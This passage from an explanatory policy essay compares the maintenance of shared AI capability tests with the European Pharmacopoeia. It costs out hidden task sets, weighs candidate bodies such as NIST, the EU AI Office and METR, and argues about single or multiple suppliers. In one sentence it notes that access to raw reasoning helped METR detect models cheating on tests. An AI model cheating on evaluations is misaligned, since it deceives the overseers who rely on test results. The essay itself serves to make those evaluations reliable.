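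Companies have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, six of them, including Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable. The same month, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded third-party evaluators and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

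Embedded evaluators should get better access than outsiders do. For example, they might see a model's raw reasoning, which helped METR detect cheating. But a team inside one company will naturally use that company's tools, so its results may be hard to compare with those of a team at another company. A common method would matter more for these teams than for outsiders, who can at least run every company's model in the same harness. The European Commission also needs a common method, now that it can test general-purpose models itself.

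### What a maintainer would have to do

| Task | For medicines | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Write methods | Volunteers draft them and national delegations vote | Similar, but new model features would force more frequent revisions |
| Hold secret materials | Rarely necessary, since the tests are public | Keep hidden tasks away from developers while testing their models |
| Assign values | EDQM and other laboratories measure the batch | Several evaluators run the reference model and agree on verdicts for transcripts |
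| Replace what wears out | About 200 batches a year | New tasks whenever models learn the old ones or solve nearly all of them |
| Settle disputes | The official method and reference standard decide | An evaluator who took no part in the first test repeats it with the official harness |
| Pay for computing | A minor cost | A cost of every test and every collaborative study |

A maintainer would also need access to the models. An official laboratory can buy tablets on the market without asking the manufacturer. An evaluator can likewise buy ordinary access to a closed model, but needs the developer's cooperation, or a legal power to demand it, to test the model without its safeguards or before its release.

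The work needn't be very expensive. If a maintainer looked after 20 tests like the specimen hacking test, and each set of hidden tasks lasted 14 months, about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4, the maintainer would have to replace about 17 sets a year. With 150 tasks in each set and an invented cost of $1,000 to write and check each task, the replacements would cost about $2.6 million a year.

Five evaluators might each run three models on every new set to assign its values. The specimen allows 2 million tokens for each of 750 attempts, so a run could use up to 1.5 billion tokens and cost at most $7,500, at an assumed price of $5 per million. With 15 runs for each of 17 sets, that would come to as much as $1.9 million a year. Thirty staff at $150,000 each would add $4.5 million. The total, $9 million, is about a tenth of EDQM's budget.

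Harder tests would cost more. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 for each of its 68 problems, so a run can cost $20,400, nearly three times as much as a run of the specimen. Even if the total were several times $9 million, the ten members of the international network of AI institutes could share it fairly easily.

EDQM's way of raising money wouldn't work as well for AI tests. Laboratories use up their vials of reference standards and have to buy more, but anyone can copy an open reference model for almost nothing. Charging for the methods would also keep out academic critics, who find many of the faults. Charging developers for each official test would leave the maintainer dependent on a handful of companies that develop the leading AI models, whereas EDQM has customers in more than a hundred countries. If five of those companies paid equal fees and one left because of a bad result, the maintainer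 would lose a fifth of its income. Governments would be safer funders, at least for the fixed costs.

### The candidates

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has the most relevant experience, because its members have already run the same tests and looked for the causes of their disagreements. It has ten members, including the United States and the EU, and the United Kingdom coordinates their work. The network could organise collaborative studies and adopt common methods, but its advice is voluntary. It exists to help institutes cooperate and has no laboratory of its own, so one or more members would have to store the hidden tasks and employ people to replace them. Institutes that depend on annual government funding may find it hard to commit to this work for ten years.

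NIST's existing work is the closest to EDQM's. It has supplied certified reference materials to laboratories for more than a century, and its AITE programme now tests AI models on hidden data. Its AI centre also works with companies, which gives it technical help that a new body would take years to arrange. Its weakness is that it answers to one government, and the centre has had three names since 2023 as that government's priorities changed. Other countries might accept its measurements, as laboratories everywhere accept its physical materials, but they would be reluctant to let it decide a dispute about an American developer.

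Unlike the others, the EU's AI Office can draw on the European Commission's power to demand access to a general-purpose model without relying on the developer's goodwill. The Commission's Joint Research Centre also produces certified reference materials, so the Commission already employs people who know how to assign a value and monitor a batch. But the Commission enforces the AI Act. If it also wrote the test and kept the hidden tasks, it would investigate a developer, supply the test used as evidence and decide the case. EDQM neither authorises medicines nor fines companies, which makes its standards easier for both sides to accept. The Joint Research Centre could supply materials under separate management, though it would still be part of the Commission.

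ISO/IEC and the European standards bodies could give a method formal status, but their committees aren't set up to run models or replace leaked tasks. The standards bodies could leave the parts that change out of the standard and refer to a task set and harness that another organisation maintains. That organisation could then revise the harness without waiting for the next edition of the standard.

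National metrology institutes, which maintain countries' units of measurement, know how to compare measurements and state their uncertainty. Under an arrangement dating from 1999, they measure the same objects, publish how far their results differ and recognise one another's calibration certificates on that basis. They also have little commercial interest in which AI company does well. But most would have to hire people who understand AI agents, and a metrologist can't decide what level of hacking skill is dangerous.

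Non-profits can move faster. MLCommons already has hidden prompts, trained marking models and published grades, and METR has unusually close access to some developers' models. Both depend on cooperation from the companies they assess. MLCommons has AI companies as members, and a developer can refuse METR access in future. Funding can compromise a test even when everyone means well, as it did when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and saw many of its private problems. A non-profit would be a stronger candidate if it had the USP's arrangement, in which a law makes the tests official, an authority enforces them and the government can step in if the organisation fails.

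An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could contribute a lot to shared AI tests without being in charge of them, because its members know how their models fail and which settings matter. Industry experts have roughly that role in the Ph. Eur., where they draft texts but can't adopt them. But thousands of companies make medicines, and their interests often conflict. If most of the people qualified to write an AI test work for four or five developers, those companies will be less of a check on each other, particularly when a rule would be inconvenient for all of them.

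A new treaty body would have the clearest mandate, but the pharmacopoeia convention shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force. The convention needed eight ratifications under Article 11 and had only eight signatories, so any of them could delay it. It entered into force in 1974, ten years after they signed it. They had foreseen the delay, so Article 17 let them apply the convention provisionally from the day of signature, as far as their constitutions allowed. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, since a test written when negotiations began could be obsolete before the last ratification.

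Membership would be harder to settle for AI. The convention is open only to European states and the EU, so the United States and China take part in the Ph. Eur. as observers. This works because European authorities can keep a foreign medicine off the market if it doesn't meet the monograph. A European AI treaty could set conditions for selling models in Europe, but it would not apply to a model that an American or Chinese company used only internally. Some of the most worrying capabilities may appear first in such models.

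### One supplier or several?

A single supplier makes agreement easier. Suppose three organisations offered hidden tests of the same skill, and their scores for the same model differed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A developer that took all three and published only the highest score would raise its reported score by 1.7 points on average without improving its model. If the score had to stay below a limit, the developer could publish the lowest and reduce its reported score by the same amount. Organisations that depend on fees would also be tempted to offer the easiest test.

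Secrecy is another reason to keep the number of organisations holding the hidden tasks small. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking them each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 5% with one organisation and about 40% with ten.

On the other hand, a central supplier's mistakes affect everyone. If it published the wrong score for a reference model, every evaluator would adjust a correct set-up until it gave the wrong score too. A single organisation is also an easier target for lobbying, and an attack or a budget cut could stop all official testing. EDQM's second site protects its stocks against a fire, but not against a bad decision by EDQM. Separate organisations can check each other's work, provided they don't copy one another's data.

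These arguments apply to different parts of the job. Methods and assigned values should come from one organisation, because two official values for the same reference model would defeat its purpose. Several institutes can still measure the value independently, as OMCLs do for an assay standard. Two or three organisations could each write and keep a different set of hidden tasks. A leak would then spoil only one set, and evaluators could switch to another while the affected organisation wrote a replacement. The organisations would have to run the same models on every set to compare their difficulty. WHO has a similar arrangement for its biological standards, which one committee adopts and three centres in different countries produce and hold.

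National rivalry could prevent even this much centralisation. International conflict has already affected the Ph. Eur., as the Council of Europe suspended Belarus's and Russia's rights as observers on the Commission in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. AI is a more sensitive subject than medicines, and a government may refuse to show its hidden tests of cyberattack skills to a foreign institute, or to let the institute examine a model that the government considers strategically important.

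Rival governments could still compare some of their results without sharing their secret test tasks. Each could run the same open models on its own tasks and publish the scores. If ten models ranked in nearly the same order on an American and a Chinese test, with steady gaps between their scores, outsiders would have reason to think the two tests measured much the same skill. They could then estimate what a score on one would mean on the other. If the orders differed, the governments would at least know that they couldn't rely on each other's results.
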